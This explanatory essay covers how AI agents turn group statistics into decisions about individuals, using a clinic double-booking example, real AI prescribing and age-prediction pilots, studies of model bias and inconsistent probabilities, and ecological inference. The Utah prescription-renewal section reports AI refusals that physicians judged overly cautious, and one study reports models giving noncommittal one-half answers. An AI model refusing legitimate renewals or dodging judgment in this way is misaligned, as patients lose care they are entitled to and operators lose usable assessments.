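# How AI agents use population statistics to decide about individuals

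## From a group statistic to a decision about one person

People have long judged single cases by what happens in most similar cases. Insurers have set premiums this way since the fourteenth century, and a doctor prescribes a drug because it helped a good share of the patients who took it in a trial. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do something similar when they book, approve, prescribe or reject. Many of them run on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. That text, called the prompt, may contain instructions, a question or a patient's file. A language-model agent is a system in which the model also chooses and carries out actions, such as adding an appointment to a clinic's calendar. Such an agent often has a population-level generalization, which is a statement about a group as a whole, such as a rate or an average,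 and must decide how to act toward one member of the group.

### The appointment example

Suppose an agent runs a clinic's appointment book and has to decide whether to double-book the slot of one patient, Dana. The clinic's records show that 30% of patients under 30 miss their appointments, as do 45% of patients who booked more than a month ahead. Dana is under 30, booked more than a month ahead, and has missed 1 of 12 past appointments. If the agent double-books and Dana comes, the clinic loses 2 units because the extra booking wasn't needed. If the agent doesn't double-book and Dana misses the appointment, the clinic loses 3 units because the slot is empty. The other two outcomes cause no loss. Later sections reuse these invented figures.

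A reference class is the group whose observed rate is used to estimate a probability for one of its members. In Dana's case, "patients under 30" is one reference class and "patients who booked more than a month ahead" is another. The base rate is how often the outcome occurs in the class, which is 30% in one class and 45% in the other. Individuating information is what is known about the particular person beyond group membership, such as Dana's attendance record.

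Hospitals already make estimates of this kind. Carter, in *How are Shelford Trusts working to reduce missed appointments*, describes a tool at Manchester University NHS Foundation Trust that gives each outpatient appointment a risk score from 1 to 100. A project at University College London Hospitals found that a history of non-attendance was the strongest predictor of another missed appointment, and that age, deprivation and type of appointment also helped predict it. The Manchester staff could use a high score to double-book the appointment, but they instead telephone the patient and try to remove whatever might keep them away, which patients will find much more welcome. At one surgical hub, missed appointments among high-risk patients fell from 44% to 14%. Carter gives no comparison group, so other causes may account for part of the fall.

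### The statistical syllogism

The reasoning that leads from the clinic's records to Dana has a standard form, which logicians call the statistical syllogism or direct inference:

- A proportion *p* of Fs are G.
- This individual is an F.
- Therefore the probability that this individual is G is *p*.

If F is "patients under 30" and G is "misses the appointment", the probability that Dana misses the appointment is 30%. Unlike in a deductive argument, a further fact about Dana can change this answer completely while both premises stay true. If all patients under 30 missed their appointments, no further fact about Dana could overturn the conclusion that Dana will miss this one.

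In *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes illustrates the resulting puzzle with a man named Jones. Jones is between fifty and sixty, and some proportion of people in that age band live at least another fifteen years. He is also in an age band that starts at fifty-five, where the proportion may be different. The arguments from the two bands both have true premises and the same form, but they can give Jones two different probabilities of living that long. Dana likewise gets 30% from one class and 45% from the other, and neither figure reflects the twelve past appointments.

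The syllogism gives a reasonable probability for someone when the agent knows only that person's group. But a 30% rate among patients under 30 does not mean that Dana misses three appointments in ten. The clinic would record the same rate if every young patient missed three in ten, or if three young patients in ten never came and the other seven always did. Treating the group's rate as a description of Dana's habits is the fallacy of division, which assumes that what is true of the whole is true of each part.

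To decide whether to double-book, the agent must also weigh the chance of a missed appointment against the costs. At the clinic's costs, double-booking is worthwhile only when that chance exceeds 40%. An agent that relies on the 30% rate therefore leaves Dana's slot alone, while one that relies on the 45% rate double-books it, even though both rates are correct.

An agent can make mistakes well before it weighs the costs. Its generalization may come from the clinic's own records or from the model's training text, where sound statistics and stereotypes can be hard to tell apart. Group data may also hide differences among members. If the generalization is a treatment's average effect, a particular patient may respond less than average or get worse. Somebody has to choose which of a person's many groups to use, then decide how much a record such as Dana's should change the estimate. Psychologists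 have long compared expert judgment with fixed statistical rules on this second task. A figure of 30% may be accurate across a thousand patients but still do a poor job of distinguishing the reliable ones from the unreliable ones. Finally, the agent may misjudge the costs, or the law may forbid it from using the group at all. The following sections discuss these problems in roughly this order.

### What changes when the model acts

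A model that answers a question about Dana can write "about 45%", and the reader can ask where the figure came from. An agent with access to the calendar may add the second booking without stating a probability, and its operators may have no way to tell whether it relied on Dana's age, the booking date, the attendance record or some mixture of these. The agent may also control what information it has, since it can act with or without opening the attendance record.

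Some systems log the numbers behind their choices. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), which proposes a method for auditing demographic bias, reproduces a request to a decision model called Laya. The request described a neighborhood with a rich part and a poor part, asked which group uses drugs, and offered three answers: poor people, rich people, or "Can't answer". The description contained no information about drug use, so "Can't answer" was correct. Laya put 83% on poor people, 14% on rich people and 3% on the correct answer. Without the log, an auditor would have seen only the choice, or in a deployed agent perhaps only its consequences. We can't tell from one logged item how often the model does this.

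An agent also differs from a receptionist in scale. A receptionist's hunch about young patients affects one desk, and the receptionist at the next desk may have a different hunch. An agent applies the same rule to everybody who fits the description, possibly in many clinics at once. If it double-books every patient who booked more than a month ahead, about 550 of 1,000 such patients will turn up and find that they share a slot. Patients with records as good as Dana's will repeatedly be among them.

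### Systems that already decide about individuals

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne without a visit to a doctor. Patients enter basic health information, including family history, and upload photographs of their face, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The system analyzes the images and recommends a treatment. It can select only from preapproved treatment pathways, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), and it offers no oral medicines. The pilot relies on the generalization that topical prescriptions work well for ordinary acne, which is why the company's chief medical advisor thought acne was a good place to start. Weekly check-ins later show whether the treatment suits the particular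 patient, and patients who do not get the results they want move up to a clinician.

Physician review loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it is issued. For roughly the next 500, the AI issues the prescriptions and a physician reviews them afterwards, on a daily schedule. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The small number of patients limits what the early stages can catch. If the system mishandled one patient in 200 at random, there would be a 61% chance of no such patient among the first 100, and about a 5% chance of none among the first 600. ASCO AI in Oncology also relays Nolla's statement that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's treatment recommendations, but this figure does not measure how patients fared. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial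 Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes state rules for twelve months, only for the activities in the company's proposal, and expressly gives no endorsement.

Doctronic runs an earlier Utah pilot that renews prescriptions patients already have. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, calls the system an autonomous AI agent. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's own reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It withheld renewal in the other 28%, and the physicians thought 31% of those refusals were overly cautious, or about 9 in every 100 cases overall. A co-founder said the company could "tune the system" to approve more, a single adjustment that would affect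 every later patient.

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) describes a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account holder is under 18 from signals such as the age of the account, the hours at which the person is active, patterns of use and the person's stated age. If the model estimates that the holder may be a minor, ChatGPT automatically restricts sensitive content, and when OpenAI is unsure, it defaults to the safer setting. OpenAI thus uses how teenagers as a group tend to use ChatGPT to decide what one person may see. This misclassifies some adults with similar habits, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that more than a few adult subscribers have ended up in the teenage version. They can regain full access by verifying their age, for example with a selfie, so information about the individual overrides the group estimate,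 but only if the adult supplies it.

Medicare, the US public health insurer for older and disabled people, started a pilot called WISeR in six states on January 1, 2026, which will run to the end of 2031, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. Patients there need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, and private companies review the requests. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, invited the companies to use AI, writes Hanson (2026) in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. It chose services that it thinks "may be fraudulent, and wasteful, or of low-value", which is a judgment about the services in general, while each request concerns one patient. A human clinician must review every denial. The companies earn a share of the expenses they avert and lose their payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, so a company can earn money from an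 uncontested denial even if the patient needed the procedure. In early 2026, CMS sent letters questioning one contractor's pattern of denials, though the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

### Two opposite errors

An agent can treat a person as the group average. In the clinic, it would give Dana a 45% chance of missing the appointment because of the booking date, and double-book the slot, even though Dana's file shows eleven of twelve appointments kept. An agent can also ignore a sound base rate. It might assume that a new patient with no record will come because every patient is an individual, or put Dana's risk at 8% because Dana missed 1 appointment in 12. Twelve appointments are too few to rely on alone, since a patient whose true chance of missing each one was 30% would still have a record at least as good as Dana's about one time in twelve.

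There is no good reason to assume in advance that language models lean mainly one way, and one experiment found evidence of leaning in both directions. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, showed four models pairs of simulated patients and asked which patient should have priority. Some of the numbers describing each patient tended to differ between two hidden groups, and Wu and Xiao controlled how well those numbers predicted medical risk. They then replaced those numbers with the values the patient would have had in the other group and measured how much the model's choice changed. For comparison, they fitted a standard regression to the same eighty labeled examples the models saw.

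When the group-linked numbers predicted nothing, the regression did not move on average, but the models moved by 21 to 29 percentage points, so they were relying on the group too much. When Wu and Xiao made the numbers informative, the regression moved by 23 points, but the models adjusted too little, hardly changing their behavior. In a version without examples, giving informative numbers names that referred to neighborhood and occupation pushed one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, 10 to 12 points below the weight that the true scoring rule supported. Learned caution about such attributes may be part of the reason, but the ordinary meaning of the new names may be too, since a higher community health index suggests that a patient is in less need.

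Other experiments have also had mixed results. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) placed agents from eighteen models in small societies with arbitrary group labels and had them play a point-sharing game. The agents favored their own group when they had watched its members favor each other, but an individual's own record could override this. This is some evidence that models don't inevitably reduce people to their group, although an arbitrary label in a game, unlike a patient's age group, carries no real base rate.

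A model may also decline to judge. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), models had to estimate how far to trust a person who reported something, and many answered exactly one half, which amounts to no assessment. The larger of two OpenAI models did so in 33% to 39% of sessions and gave full trust in nearly all the others. Just describing the person as left-handed or tall made answers of one half far more common. Such an answer discards any information the model could have used, including a good base rate, even though it can look like restraint.

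Whether relying on a group is a mistake depends on what the group predicts, not just on the size of the effect. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the models Wu and Xiao tested, moved by 24 points when it should not have moved at all, and by 21 when it should have moved by 23.

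## How generalizations get into a language model's answers

If an agent puts a patient's risk of missing an appointment at 45%, it may have learned that figure in training, the process in which developers adjust a model's internal numbers until it predicts text well. Or it may have read the figure while working, in the clinic's records, a search result or a published study. A model can learn the wrong rate for a group in training, and the sources it reads while working can make claims about the group without giving a rate.

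### Frequencies in text and frequencies in the world

During training, a model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training software then raises the probability of the word that actually came next. After many repetitions, the model's probabilities approximate how often words follow one another in the text. If writers often continue "young patients tend to" with "miss appointments", the model will too. The procedure does not compare the text with any clinic's attendance records.

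How often something is described in text can differ greatly from how often it happens, because people choose what to write about. Suppose 30 of every 100 young patients miss an appointment, and one in ten of those who miss it posts about it online, compared with one in a hundred of those who attend. On average, the 100 patients produce 3 posts about missed appointments and 0.7 about kept ones, so about 81% of the posts describe a missed appointment, although only 30% of the patients missed one. People who write online also differ from the population in age, education and language, and old text stays in circulation after the rates it describes have changed. Developers then usually train the model further on answers that human raters prefer, which shifts the model's probabilities again but doesn't necessarily make them more accurate.

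*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of how well models know real population rates, built from ten large US data sources. These include the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, several federal health surveys, a survey of household finances and the FBI's arrest statistics. In 75 of the 169 tasks, the model must give a distribution by one attribute, such as marijuana use by age. The other 94 combine two to five attributes, as in diabetes by age, sex, race and income.

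For models with public weights, the researchers could read each answer's probability directly. They might ask whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, with "yes" as answer A and "no" as answer B. If the model gives A a probability of 0.01 and B a probability of 0.03, with the rest going to other words, its implied rate is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03), or 25%. The researchers compared this with the survey rate.

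They scored each task from 0 to 100. A score of 100 means the model's rates differ from the survey's by no more than sampling error. A score of 0 means the model is no more accurate than the better of two rules that require no real knowledge of the rates. One rule gives every answer the same probability. The other, used only on yes-or-no tasks, gives the more common answer a probability of 100%. Suppose the true rate on a yes-or-no task is 20% and the model's is 35%. The model is 15 points off, while the better rule, which gives 0%, is 20 points off. The model's score is 100 × (1 − 15/20), or 25.

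The best models averaged 22 on the tasks with one attribute and 17 on the tasks with several. These scores may be too low. A model asked whether a 16-year-old has used marijuana may pick the more likely answer, and the scoring then treats a confident "no" as a claim that no 16-year-old has. When Plečko and colleagues asked for the probability instead, Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 17 to 33 on the tasks with several attributes and Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 13 to 33. But a rule that gave every group the true national rate scored 46. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open models on a subset of 63 tasks, but they didn't beat this rule either. The rule had some advantage because it used the correct national rate, while the models had to estimate theirs. Even so, an agent that looked up the national rate and applied it to everybody would have been more accurate than one that relied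 on any of these models' group estimates.

The models did best on arrests, occupations, college degrees and census questions. The exact tables for three of these four sources are on public websites, so the models may have been recalling tables from their training data. Nobody publishes a table for most combinations of four or five attributes. The researchers also wrote 2,500 short life stories whose subjects matched a national drug survey and trained two small models on them. Both models still scored zero on the 33 drug-use tasks with several attributes when asked for probabilities. This is weak evidence about full-scale training, which uses vastly more text, but it suggests that a model can be trained on text about a representative set of people without learning the rates among them.

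Stronger models have since replaced all of these, and the newer ones recall some population figures exactly. Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026), in *Same Place, Different Answer*, asked three recent OpenAI models about Cook County, Illinois, which contains Chicago. All three gave the county's exact 2020 population in every run. The researchers also asked about census tracts, the small areas into which the Census Bureau divides a county. For each model, at most 3 of about 890 answers matched the official count. The models apparently recalled the figure for a large and much-discussed population and estimated the figures for small ones. A decision about one person often depends on figures for a narrow group, which an agent is also likely to estimate.

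### Whether the estimates fit together

An estimate can be checked even when nobody knows the true rate, because the rates in the parts of a population determine the rate in the whole. Suppose 40% of a clinic's patients are under 30 and miss 30% of their appointments, while the other 60% miss 20%, and both groups book equally often. The rate for the whole clinic must then be:

0.40 × 30% + 0.60 × 20% = 12% + 12% = 24%

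The overall rate is the average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share of the population (the law of total probability). If a model gives these shares and group rates but puts the clinic's overall rate at 35%, at least one of its answers must be wrong.

Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, tested models from leading developers in this way. They divided a population in two, then each half in two, and so on, producing a tree of ever narrower subpopulations. They described each subpopulation to the model in words, asked for an estimate, and combined the answers into an estimate for the whole population. They compared the results from coarse and fine divisions with each other and with the model's direct answer about everybody, and found widespread violations of the law.

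Wolf and colleagues also found a pattern they call the macro fallacy. They had models answer as members of a described group. Combining a model's estimates for narrow subpopulations often matched human data better than asking it directly about the whole population. This held across tasks and across different ways of dividing the population. The researchers conclude that the models contain relevant information about subpopulations but do not reliably use it when they answer about the whole population.

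This is compatible with the poor group estimates in the 2025 benchmark, because errors about different groups can cancel out in the total. Suppose a model estimates a rate of 42% for the clinic's under-30s and 12% for everyone else. The weighted average is 0.40 × 42% + 0.60 × 12%, which is the correct 24%, although the first estimate is 12 points too high and the second is 8 points too low. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can match a national distribution in this way even when every subgroup estimate is wrong. An accurate total therefore does not justify applying the model's group rates to individuals. The 42% estimate is above the clinic's 40% threshold for double-booking, so an agent using it would double-book every patient under 30, even though their true rate of 30% is below the threshold.

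Shah and colleagues measured how large such inconsistencies can be. Each census tract consists of smaller areas called block groups, whose populations add up exactly to the tract's. The researchers asked about 30 tracts and their 89 block groups, one area at a time, using six models, two of them at more than one level of reasoning effort. The sum of a model's block-group answers typically differed from its tract answer by 12% to 21%. Random variation between runs would have produced a gap of only 3% to 8%. More reasoning did not reduce GPT-6.1 Sol's median gap, which was 12.0% at low effort and 13.4% at high effort. A second study, with 300 tracts and a plan fixed in advance, found the same problem in all three models it tested.

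The likely cause is that the models pulled each estimate toward a typical size. When one block group had ten times the population of another, GPT-6.1 Sol's estimate for it was only about 4 times as large, and the estimate from Grok 4.7, a model from xAI, was about 2.2 times as large. Pulling estimates toward a typical size is sensible when an estimator is unsure about a single area, and ordinary regressions given the same information did it too. But if every block group gets a roughly typical estimate, the tract's total grows with the number of block groups, whatever its real population. In tracts with six or seven block groups, the models' block-group estimates typically added up to 24% to 44% more than their own estimates for the whole tract.

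The label itself changed the models' estimates. Sixty of the 300 tracts contain just one block group, so the tract and the block group are the same place. For these places, the models' estimates were still 17% to 29% lower when the prompt called the place a block group instead of a tract. These are population estimates, and estimates of how people behave may not shift by the same amount. But an agent's estimate for a group of patients may also depend on how the prompt describes the group, even when the patients are the same.

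Combining a model's inconsistent answers can also make them more accurate. When Shah and colleagues averaged each tract answer with the sum of its block groups, the typical tract error fell by 3 to 6 percentage points in every setting. When asked about a tract and all its block groups in a single request, the models gave answers that added up almost perfectly. But in four of the five settings the block-group estimates became less accurate, because the models tended to pick a total and divide it among the block groups. Consistent answers can still be badly wrong. Multiplying the county's average population density by each area's size gives figures that add up exactly, but the typical tract figure is off by 62%.

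Models do better when the prompt contains the evidence. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven recent models short sets of records from which they had to infer a hidden fact. In one kind of problem, several sources, each with a track record, report on a claim, and the hidden fact is whether one of the sources is careful or careless. In separate requests, Potash asked for the probability that the claim is true, the probability that the source is careful, and the probability that the claim is true if the source is careful and if it is careless. Under the law of total probability, the last three answers determine what the first should be.

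The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the values implied by their other answers by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest gap, equivalent to about nine points for a probability near one half. GPT-6.1 Sol did well here but poorly on the census areas. Although the two studies use different measures, the contrast suggests that the model can combine probabilities well enough and that its errors come more from estimates it has to supply from training.

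Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate unstable answers from beliefs that really conflict. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would shrink them. Gemini's tended to persist across wordings, so asking again would not remove them. In all seven models, direct answers were on average two to five times as far from the truth where the gap was large as where it was small. An operator could therefore use these gaps to find doubtful estimates without knowing the true rates, although a small gap would not prove an estimate right.

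Splitting a question among several components makes the problem worse. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) describes an agent that splits up the question of which sector would produce the year's largest stock-market debut by a US AI startup. Four specialist components each estimated the probability of one possible answer, and their estimates were 39%, 73%, 67% and 71%. Only one of the four outcomes can happen, so the probabilities should total 100%, but they total 250%. Each figure looks reasonable alone, and a component that receives only its own question can't detect the conflict.

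### What a summary leaves out

An agent that cannot rely on a remembered rate can look one up, but searching does not guarantee a better answer. Plečko and colleagues let GPT-4.1 search the web on eleven tasks where it had scored zero, and it scored zero on all of them again. In Potash's test, all seven models solved the synthetic problems almost exactly when the prompt stated every number. An agent that opens the clinic's own table of attendance rates similarly gets numbers, but one that retrieves a medical study usually gets prose, which it often shortens before using.

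In a hypothetical trial, 120 adults with moderate symptoms took a drug or a placebo for eight weeks, and symptom scores fell by 3 points more, on average, in the drug group. A short summary might read that the drug "reduced symptoms in this sample". This omits the size of the effect, the length of treatment and the comparison with placebo, but it still describes something that happened to particular people. A slightly shorter summary reads that the drug "reduces symptoms". Dropping "in this sample" and switching to the present tense turns a result about 120 people into a general claim about the drug.

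Linguists call a sentence of this second kind a generic. It describes a category without saying how many members it covers, as "most" or "75%" would. "Children like sweets" may refer to some, most or all children. People accept "ducks lay eggs" as true even though male ducks don't lay any. Generics are useful in conversation because they allow exceptions, but they leave out information needed for a decision about one patient, including how many people benefited, by how much, at what dose, and whether they resembled the patient.

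*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured how often models make this change. Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts. Of these, 4,300 summarized abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 summarized full medical articles. They classed a conclusion as generalized if it was generic, described the results in the present tense, or recommended an action.

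One example concerns the diabetes drug dulaglutide. The original abstract reported that two specified weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were already taking certain other treatments, and that the drug had no effect on body mass index. The summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. It left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo comparison, and its general claim of safety went well beyond the original conclusion. An agent that saved only this summary could not tell whether the result covered a patient who needed a different dose or years of treatment.

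Across all models, the odds of a generalized conclusion were twice as high in the summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts themselves. The researchers also tried three prompts. One asked for a summary, one told the model to work step by step, and one told it not to introduce inaccuracies. The table shows the results for 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a generalized conclusion. Each figure is how many more of the 100 texts contained such a conclusion after the model summarized them.

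| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

The three worst models, ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 70B and DeepSeek, overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. Asking for accuracy increased overgeneralization in every model tested with that prompt except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and nearly doubled the odds overall. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, much as people told not to think of something find it harder to avoid, but they did not test this. Another possible explanation is that a model told to be accurate writes in a more authoritative style that favors the present tense. An operator therefore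 cannot assume that telling a model to be accurate will keep its answers within the limits of a study.

Human writers can avoid this mistake. Medical experts had summarized the 100 full articles for other doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalized. The odds of generalizing were nearly five times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'. University press offices, which want attention for their research, might have done worse than these experts.

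The figures do not measure how often the summaries were false. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether a broader claim was justified, and a drug that reduced symptoms in a large, well-run trial may well reduce them in most similar patients. A summary could also count as overgeneralized just because it put a result in the present tense. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the percentages are not a guide to the models that agents use in late 2026. Newer models in the study were not reliably better than older ones. ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did worse than their predecessors, while all the Claude models stayed close to the original texts.

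Training probably shapes how models interpret text as well as what information they retain. Earlier research found that scientists often overgeneralize in their papers, so a model may learn to do the same from them. Human raters may then reinforce this by preferring confident, widely applicable answers to ones full of conditions. The setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words also matters. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at the least random setting than at the more usual setting of 0.7.

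The same loss can occur with the clinic's own data. Suppose an agent reads that 30% of patients under 30 miss their appointments and saves the note "young patients miss appointments". The note is acceptable as a generic statement, but it would fit a rate of 70% equally well. When the agent later decides about Dana, it cannot compare the note with the 40% threshold for double-booking. Unless it goes back to the records, it has to use a rate from its training.

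## What data about groups show about their members

An agent that looks up a rate may find only totals. Suppose the clinic kept no table of attendance by age, and the agent had to rely on a report from the local health district. The report shows that 40% of patients are under 30 and that 24% of all patients miss their appointments. To decide about young patients, the agent needs the share of under-30s who miss their appointments, which the report doesn't include.

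Ecological inference means estimating facts about individuals from data recorded only for groups. Researchers use it when they can't collect the individual data. In *Information in Ecological Inference*, King, Rosen and Tanner (2004) mention historians who want to know who voted for the Nazi party, and American courts that must decide whether racial groups vote differently even though ballots are secret.

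### Robinson's correlations

In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist W. S. Robinson showed how badly inferences from groups to their members can fail. Robinson used the 1930 US census to compare correlations among people with correlations among places. A correlation runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if two traits tend to occur together, negative if one tends to occur without the other, and zero if they have no linear relationship.

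| Traits | Individuals | States | Nine regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black and being illiterate | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born and being illiterate | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

Among individuals, race and illiteracy were only weakly correlated. About 16% of Black people and 3% of white people were illiterate, so most people in both groups could read. But illiteracy was higher in regions with larger Black populations, and the correlation across regions was 0.946. Anyone who applied this figure to individuals would wrongly conclude that race almost determined whether a person could read.

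The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy even changes sign between individuals and regions. About 10% of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3% of people born in the United States. Yet regions with more immigrants had less illiteracy, because immigrants tended to settle where the native-born population was more literate. An agent with only the regional figures would treat foreign birth as evidence that somebody could read, when it was evidence of the opposite. Later researchers found errors in the state data and corrected the correlation from −0.526 to −0.46, which is still negative.

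The two kinds of correlation can differ because they depend on different counts. Of New England's 6.7 million people, 76,000 were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. The regional correlation uses only these totals for each region. The individual correlation also depends on how many people were both Black and illiterate, which was 4,000 in New England but could have been any number from 0 to 76,000 with the same totals.

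Robinson gave the exact relation between the two, which we can rearrange as:

*r* = η<sub>X</sub> η<sub>Y</sub> *r*<sub>e</sub> + √(1 − η<sub>X</sub>²) √(1 − η<sub>Y</sub>²) *r*<sub>w</sub>

Here *r* is the correlation among all individuals, *r*<sub>e</sub> is the correlation among areas, and *r*<sub>w</sub> is the average correlation among people who live in the same area. The two η terms measure how strongly each trait clusters by area. Each is 0 if every area has the same percentage of people with the trait, and 1 if everyone within each area is alike. Suppose both are 0.3, the correlation among areas is −0.6, and the correlation within areas is 0.2. Then *r* = 0.09 × (−0.6) + 0.91 × 0.2, or about 0.13, which is a weak positive correlation among individuals despite the strong negative one among areas. The correlation among areas has little weight in this sum because most of the variation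 is among people in the same area, and averaging by area removes it. Merging small areas into large ones removes more of it, which is why Robinson's regional correlations are stronger than the state ones.

Researchers now use the term "ecological fallacy" to mean assuming that a relationship among groups also holds among their members. Some language-modeling papers, such as *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* (Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues, 2026), instead use it to mean ignoring which texts share an author.

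### What the totals rule out

Totals still carry some information. In 1953 Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis pointed out that they limit what the group rates can be. In the district's report, let *y* be the rate of missed appointments among the under-30s and *o* the rate among older patients. If each patient has one appointment, the two rates must satisfy:

0.40 × *y* + 0.60 × *o* = 0.24

If no older patient misses an appointment, *o* is 0 and *y*, the rate among the under-30s, is 0.24 / 0.40, or 60%. As *o* rises, *y* falls, and it reaches 0 when *o* is 40%. So *y* could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. In a district of 1,000 patients, the 240 who miss their appointments could all be among the 400 young patients or all be among the 600 older ones.

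For any group that makes up a share *X* of a population with overall rate *T*, King and colleagues give the limits as:

max(0, (*T* − (1 − *X*)) / *X*) ≤ *y* ≤ min(1, *T* / *X*)

The lower limit rises above zero only when the rest of the population is too small to account for all the cases. These limits need no assumption except that the totals are correct. (Similar bounds limit what a trial can show about who benefits from a treatment, which the next section takes up.)

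Whether the limits help depends on the decision. The clinic's threshold for double-booking is 40%, which is between the limits of 0 and 60%, so the agent can't tell from the report whether the young patients' rate justifies double-booking. If the overall rate were 12%, the upper limit would be 30%, and the agent would know that the group's rate was below the threshold.

Totals for smaller groups can narrow the range. Suppose the same district totals come from two clinics with 500 patients each. One has 350 young patients and 100 missed appointments, and the other has 50 young patients and 140 missed appointments. At most 100 young patients at the first clinic and 50 at the second can have missed an appointment. That is 150 of the district's 400 young patients, so the upper limit falls from 60% to 37.5%, which is below the threshold. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) extends the bounds to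 quantities that can take any value from 0 to 1, and proposes the width of the interval as an "ecological fallacy index" that analysts can compute from area data alone.

The limits are usually tighter for a large group than for a small one. In one voting precinct that King and colleagues describe, 88% of adults were Black and turnout was 19%. Black turnout there had to be between about 7% and 21%, but white turnout could have been anywhere from 0 to 100%.

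### Estimates that need an assumption

Also in 1953, Leo Goodman proposed a way to get a single estimate by comparing many areas. Suppose three clinics have 20%, 40% and 60% young patients, and their overall rates of missed appointments are 22%, 24% and 26%. On a graph, the three clinics fall on a straight line. Extending the line gives a rate of 30% for a clinic with only young patients and 20% for a clinic with none. These are the true rates from the earlier example.

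Goodman's method works only if a group's rate does not change systematically with the group's share of the area, which is called the constancy assumption. Suppose young patients miss 30% of appointments at all three clinics, but older patients miss 10%, 20% and 40%, perhaps because the clinics with more young patients are harder to reach by bus. The overall rates are then 14%, 24% and 34%. These again lie on a line, but it gives estimates of 54% for young patients and 4% for older ones. An agent using these estimates would double-book every young patient, although their true rate is below the threshold. It could not detect the error from the totals, because the line fits exactly and, if the clinics are equally large, 54% is within the Duncan and Davis limits.

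In the 1968 presidential election, the segregationist candidate George Wallace did better in North Carolina counties with larger Black populations. White voters in the state supported him more where more Black people lived. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, cite a survey in which only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states reported voting for Wallace. Someone who saw only the county results could wrongly conclude that Black voters favored him. In neighboring South Carolina, Wallace did worse in counties with larger Black populations.

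In 1997 the political scientist Gary King combined Goodman's regression with the bounds. Each clinic's totals restrict its two rates to a line of possible pairs. In the district's report, one end of the line is 60% for young patients and 0% for older ones, the other end is 0% and 40%, and the true pair of 30% and 20% lies between them. King's model assumes that the true pairs for different clinics form a single cluster. It uses all the lines to estimate where the cluster is, and then estimates which part of each clinic's line is most probable. Its estimates therefore stay within the bounds, while Goodman's can be negative or exceed 100%. By the 2000s, experts were using the method in redistricting disputes in most American states.

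David Freedman and three other statisticians tested King's method on data where they knew the right answers. Their 1998 review, which Freedman, Klein and colleagues reprinted as *On “Solutions” to the Ecological Inference Problem* (2009), reports that the method's estimates were far from the truth and its built-in checks were unreliable. The method did no better than Goodman's regression, and a much cruder rule, the neighborhood model, was more accurate than either. The neighborhood model assumes that group membership makes no difference within an area. If 100 of a precinct's 500 voters are Hispanic and a candidate gets 90 votes, it assigns a fifth of those votes, or 18, to Hispanic voters.

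In *The Future of Ecological Inference Research* (1999), King replied that the critics had misunderstood the method and their own results, and had refused to share their data and software. In *Geography, Statistics, and Ecological Inference*, part of a later exchange with other reviewers, King argued that the method withstands wrong assumptions better than Goodman's regression, though how much better depends on the data. He also argued that analysts can often tell when the bounds are informative. Freedman's group answered in *Rejoinder to King* (2009) that the method works when its assumptions hold, but that its checks can't show whether they do.

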